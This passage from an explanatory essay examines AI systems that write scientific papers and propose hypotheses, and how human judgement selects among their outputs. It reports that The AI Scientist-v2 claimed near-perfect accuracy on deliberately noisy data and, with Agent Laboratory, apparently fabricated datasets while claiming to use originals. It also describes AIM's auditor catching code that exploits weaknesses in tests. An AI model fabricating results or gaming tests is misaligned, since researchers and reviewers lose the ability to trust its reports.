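The same denominator problem affects claims about AI systems that write whole papers. Staff at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, chose three papers from the output of The AI Scientist-v2 and submitted them to a workshop at the ICLR 2025 conference. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it, as arranged with the organisers. Workshops also accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference does.

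The success rate of one in three applies to the papers that people picked. If the staff chose from only three papers, it is also the system's own success rate. If they chose from sixty, the other 57 may all have been unpublishable, and much of the credit belongs to the people who recognised the good ones. This matters because a laboratory that buys such a system gets all sixty papers and needs its own people to pick out the good ones.

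Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* describes a similar case. Autoscience Institute built a system named Carl, and reviewers for an AI conference accepted three of Carl's four papers without knowing that a machine was involved. Human input varied from paper to paper, so the acceptances are not a clear measure of Carl's own contribution.

Choosing the results that look best can be risky when an AI system sometimes invents them. Undark reports a test by Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and colleagues. They gave The AI Scientist-v2 a task with noise deliberately added to the data, which made near-perfect accuracy impossible, yet the system reported 95% and sometimes 100%. It and another system, Agent Laboratory, also seem to have made up datasets at times while stating that they had used the originals. Someone who reads 20 such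 papers and submits the three with the strongest results will tend to choose the invented ones. This is a form of the optimizer's curse that averaging several readers' judgments won't correct, because every reader sees the same false number. Shah proposes that journals and conferences check the logs and code behind AI-written papers, and laboratories choosing among such papers could do the same.

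### A withdrawn study of expert judgement

For about six months, one paper seemed to settle how much judgement matters when AI supplies the ideas. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a large company where an AI tool had begun suggesting new materials to scientists. In its account, scientists with good judgement gained a great deal because they knew which suggestions to test, while others wasted effort on poor ones.

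In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the paper's data, or in the truth of the research, and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It also said the author was no longer at the university. Privacy rules prevented MIT from publishing the details, so outsiders can't tell which of the figures, if any, rest on real measurements. None of the paper's figures, including those repeated in later articles, can be used even as rough estimates.

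The claim could still be true. The selection formula implies that a better judge gains more from the same pool, but it can't show how much real scientists differ in judgement, or whether those differences persist from one project to the next. Measuring that would require a record of many scientists' choices and their results, which the paper appeared to offer.

### Testing in place of choosing

Google DeepMind (2026), announcing the Co-Scientist paper, described finding the right hypothesis as a significant bottleneck in science. Anton Sinitskiy, a chemist at Northeastern University quoted by Infobae, argues that the bottleneck is validation, which remains slow even though a machine can propose anything. The two views imply different investments, and which is right depends on how much a test costs.

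Zitnik notes that in mathematics and program search, where testing takes almost no resources, methods that generate and score huge numbers of candidates have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. For biomedicine, she leaves the choice of experiments to scientists and has the AI keep a record that links every result to the hypothesis behind it. Such a record would also help with selection if it included the hypotheses that nobody tested and the reasons for dropping them.

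In machine-learning research, software has begun to choose the next idea to test based on the results of earlier ones. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system that borrows from Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding the best option when each trial takes substantial resources. The method uses the results so far to estimate which untested options are promising, then balances trying those against trying options whose value is more uncertain.

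AIM groups its ideas by theme and ranks both the themes and the untested ideas within them. For each parallel run, a language model decides whether to follow a theme that has done well or try a neglected one. Other agents write the code, and a fixed test scores it. AIM then records what it has learned and adds new ideas to the pool, including repairs of failed attempts and combinations of earlier ideas. It also decides how many ideas to test at once. A larger batch covers more ideas but delays using the results to choose the next ones.

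AIM's auditor is the component most relevant to human laboratories. Suppose AIM tests the idea that a new memory layout will speed up a sorting program, but the agent writing the code gets the speed-up from an unrelated trick. Without the auditor, the system would credit the memory layout and generate more ideas like it. The auditor rewrites the record to credit the score to what the code did, and discards the result if the code exploited a weakness in the test. Human groups face the same risk when a student quietly changes a method to make it work and the laboratory then draws conclusions about the original idea.

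On ten programming and model-building tasks, AIM's average scores were higher than the strongest rival system's by 1.6 percentage points on one group of tasks and 4.9 on the other. AIM also reached the rival's best score up to 3.1 times faster. The smaller lead may be partly luck, and because Choi and colleagues compared whole systems, better selection may not be the only reason for the gains. Their mathematical analysis shows more clearly that spreading tests over many distinct ideas helps more when a task has many plausible directions and only a few good ones, which is also when a person's first choice is most likely to be wrong.

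Robin shows the same approach at the pace of laboratory biology. The first five drugs didn't have to include the best treatment, because the result for Y-27632 led the second round to focus on ROCK blockers. A laboratory that can run two rounds should therefore choose the first batch partly for what it will learn, by testing drugs that act in different ways rather than five versions of the favourite.

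### Who will be able to judge

Pertl and Overholt could correct Co-Scientist because they knew enough cancer biology to notice that it had the question backwards. According to Infobae, Dolgin's feature concludes that judging an AI's idea may take more knowledge than ever, just as students get fewer chances to acquire that knowledge by doing the work themselves. Undark reports that critics also worry that AI systems could displace the next generation of researchers.

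People who build these tools expect researchers to move to higher-level work. Le Cong, a Stanford geneticist and co-founder of the start-up Phylo, talks of moving humans up the value chain, and Sakana has made much the same prediction. This assumes people can do higher-level work without having done lower-level work. Ross King, a computational biologist at the University of Cambridge, says that AI-written protocols are usually not very good and amount to recipes. A novice may not notice problems in them that an experienced experimenter could fix.

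Nobody has measured whether young scientists who work with these systems become worse judges. The nearest evidence comes from schools. In a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found that students who had practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 17% worse than others in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the loss. School exercises are very different from cancer biology, but the result suggests that how students use a tool matters as much as whether they use it. Berg's comparison of circus creators with managers is consistent with this.

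The Whitehead case supports the worry less than it seems to, because one of the people who caught the errors, Pertl, is a doctoral student, the kind of junior researcher whose training is supposed to be at risk. But she may have learned her biology before AI tools were common, and a student who starts now might not learn it as well. If so, the damage will take years to appear and will then be hard to separate from the effects of other changes in how laboratories train people.

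The harm from losing expertise also depends on what experts contribute. Wen and colleagues' experts did no better than chance at picking the winning method from difficult pairs, so a field whose members knew less might lose little accuracy on such choices. But people who know the field can spot a misread question, a copied method or an impossible accuracy figure. Whether a proposal contains one of these errors has a right answer, and a single error can make a whole pool worthless. Supervisors who want to protect this skill could have students look for errors in an AI's proposals before anyone discusses which is most exciting.
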